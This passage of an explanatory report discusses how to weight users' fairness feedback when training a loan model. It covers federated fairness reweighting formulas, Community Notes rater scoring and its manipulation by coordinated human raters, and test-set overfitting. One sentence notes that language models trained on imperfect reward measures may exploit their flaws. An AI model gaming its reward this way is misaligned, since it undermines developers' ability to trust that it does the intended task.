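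Later methods change the formula. *Improving Fairness in AI Models on Electronic Health Records* (2023) combines a client's previous weight with its own fairness score, so it rewards fairness directly. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) restates FairFed by multiplying the client's base weight by $\exp(-\beta\Delta_k)$, so the result can never be negative. *Geometric Fairness-Aware Routing for Federated Edge Networks* (2026) multiplies each client's number of examples by 1 minus an inequality score and keeps that score below a maximum. If the maximum were 0.5, no client could lose more than half its weight before rescaling.

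None of these formulas would work directly on users, because they require each client to have enough data to measure fairness on its own. The smallest census client had 3,064 people, while some users give only a handful of judgments. If none of those judgments involves a woman who repaid, the user's EOD is undefined. FairFed handles missing values by comparing accuracy instead, which does not measure fairness. A developer should replace $\Delta_k$ with the change in fairness that the user's feedback causes, measured on a common set of past loans.

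### Scoring raters in Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of the social network X attach notes to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. It is the largest of these systems, with about 1.5 million raters and 3 million notes according to *Needs More Ratings* (2026). Documentation in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the formula for scoring a rater:

$$\text{score} = \frac{s-10h}{t}$$

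A rater has $t$ valid ratings, of which $s$ matched the final verdict on the note. The penalty $h$ counts notes that the rater called helpful but that others clearly identified as harassment or abuse. The system scores the notes with everyone's ratings, calculates the rater scores, then scores the notes again without raters below 0.66. A rater with 21 matches in 30 valid ratings scores 0.70 and stays. If that rater had also called one abusive note helpful, the score would be 0.37.

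This method removes raters who fall below a threshold and applies no shrinkage. Raters need ten ratings in total, but only one has to be valid. A rater who matches the verdict 80 percent of the time would therefore have a one in five chance of exclusion if only one of their ratings were valid.

The system treats notes more cautiously. *Needs More Ratings* calculates that every note effectively starts with about nine "ghost ratings" of zero helpfulness, so a few enthusiastic ratings cannot get it published. A developer could protect users in the same way by starting each one with several imaginary judgments of average effect.

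Another feature worth copying is that a rating is valid only if the rater made it before they could have known the verdict. In the loan example, the developer could count only judgments that users made before seeing how others had marked the application or how the measures had changed.

The main weakness is that raters help decide the verdicts used to score them. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the system's public code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. The filter caught most bad raters while they were few. Once about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the consensus enough to pass the filter, and the system published no helpful notes. The simulated raters behaved more simply than real people, so the percentage may not apply to real raters. A developer can avoid this weakness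 by measuring effects on past loans that users cannot alter.

### How weighting fails

The most common mistake is to use the same data to set the weights and to report the result. Suppose a developer uses the test set to estimate the effects of 58 users, each with a standard error of 3 points, and none of the users has any real effect. If the developer keeps only the users with positive estimates, about 29 remain, with an average measured effect of about +2.4 points. On new test cases, their average effect would be about zero.

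Tuning can cause the same problem. Ezzeldin and colleagues tried several settings for each method and reported the ones with the best EOD, which makes all the methods look better than they would with settings chosen on separate data. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver mention earlier studies that calculated weights on the test set. A developer should split past loans into three parts, one for setting the weights, one for choosing settings such as the floor, and one for the final report.

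Users may also change their ratings to score well on the measure. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines Community Notes before and after September 2022, when it began requiring people to make ratings that matched the final verdicts before they could write notes. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the system's scale of viewpoints fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Among 1,202 people active both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Minority raters also shifted away from controversial notes, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

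The study had no control group, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, so the new rule may not explain all of this. But the rule clearly gives raters an incentive to match the verdict they expect. In Alimohammadi and colleagues' model, people report a mix of their own view and the expected verdict. Someone who would rate a note 0.2 but expects a verdict of 0.8 reports 0.5 if both count equally. A loan reviewer whose influence depended on DPR could similarly object to every rejection of a woman without reading the applications.

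Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are after the model accounts for their viewpoint and general leniency. Each rater's weight is 1 divided by the remaining variance, so a rater with a variance of 0.04 counts four times as much as one with 0.16. This weighting lowered the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28 percent and the mean error by 6 percent. For loan decisions, it would protect consistent dissenters, but it would need a cap because a user who marked every decision as fair would be perfectly predictable and get an infinite weight.

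A floor and a cap also weaken users' incentive to tailor their feedback to the measure, because they have less influence to gain. Keeping users' weights close to equal serves the same purpose as a safeguard used in training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that a model trained to score well on an imperfect measure may exploit its flaws, so developers penalize the model for moving too far from an earlier version.

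Weights also go out of date as the model changes. The made-up lender accepts 60 percent of men and 45 percent of women. Suppose one user's feedback raises women's acceptance rate by 10 points for each unit of weight. At a weight of 1, DPR rises from 0.75 to 0.92, and at 1.5 it reaches 1. At 4.2, the weight the proportional rule gave A, the lender would accept 87 percent of women, and DPR would fall to 0.69. Changing one user's weight can also change everyone else's effect. The developer should take small steps, measure the effects again after each one, and gradually move old weights back toward 1 unless new feedback supports them.

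Improving fairness on one attribute can worsen it on another. In the first study by Taka and colleagues, weights based only on AOD for gender would reward nearly everyone's unfair marks, including the many that worsened AOD for age. The IFFair tests would not reveal this problem because they checked only one attribute per dataset.

A developer can score each user by their overall effect and protect each group with a fairness floor on the finished model. This is simpler than scoring each user by their worst result across all attributes and measures, which would require comparing each score with those from random feedback. With nine independent estimates and no real effects, the worst would average about 1.5 standard errors below zero, so harmless users would look harmful without that comparison.

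### Why not optimize the measure directly?

If the weights only serve to raise DPR or lower AOD, a developer could train the model to do that without user feedback. A simple correction would also take one training run instead of the many needed to measure every user's effect.

One such correction is the simple method mentioned earlier, which weights rows by group and label. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women repaid. If repayment were unrelated to gender, 50 of each would have repaid, so each woman who repaid gets a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and each man who repaid gets 50/60, or 0.83. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver call this method "very competitive". For race in the COMPAS data, it lowered AOD to 0.007, close to FairShap's result, at almost the same accuracy.

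The objection is right about any measure that the developer has already chosen and can calculate, because weighting users' feedback is a slow and noisy way to improve it. But feedback still adds information in at least two cases.

The first is when users care about something the developer did not think to measure and direct optimization would not reveal. Nakao and colleagues say researchers still need to test users' feedback against the users' own criteria.

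The second is when many models do equally well on the measure. The made-up lender has rejected 55 of 100 women, and accepting any three of them would bring DPR to 0.8. There are 26,235 ways to choose the three, and users may have good reasons to prefer some over others. EOD and AOD would narrow the choice only by separating the women who would repay from those who would not.

This suggests that the developer can build the required level of fairness into training and use feedback to choose among the models that meet it. The developer then no longer has to keep adjusting users' weights to improve measured fairness. The weights can stay close to equal, with discounts for unreliable answers or for confirmed harm that has no known cause.

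Nobody appears to have tested any of these weighting methods on ordinary users' judgments of fairness, so a developer should compare them before relying on one. The comparison should use past loans that played no part in setting the weights, and it should include a model with equal weights, one with adjusted weights, one that optimizes the measure without feedback, and one that combines direct optimization with equally weighted feedback. It should also include the criteria that users named at the start. If adjusted weights do not beat equal weights by at least the minimum meaningful change, the developer should keep the weights equal.
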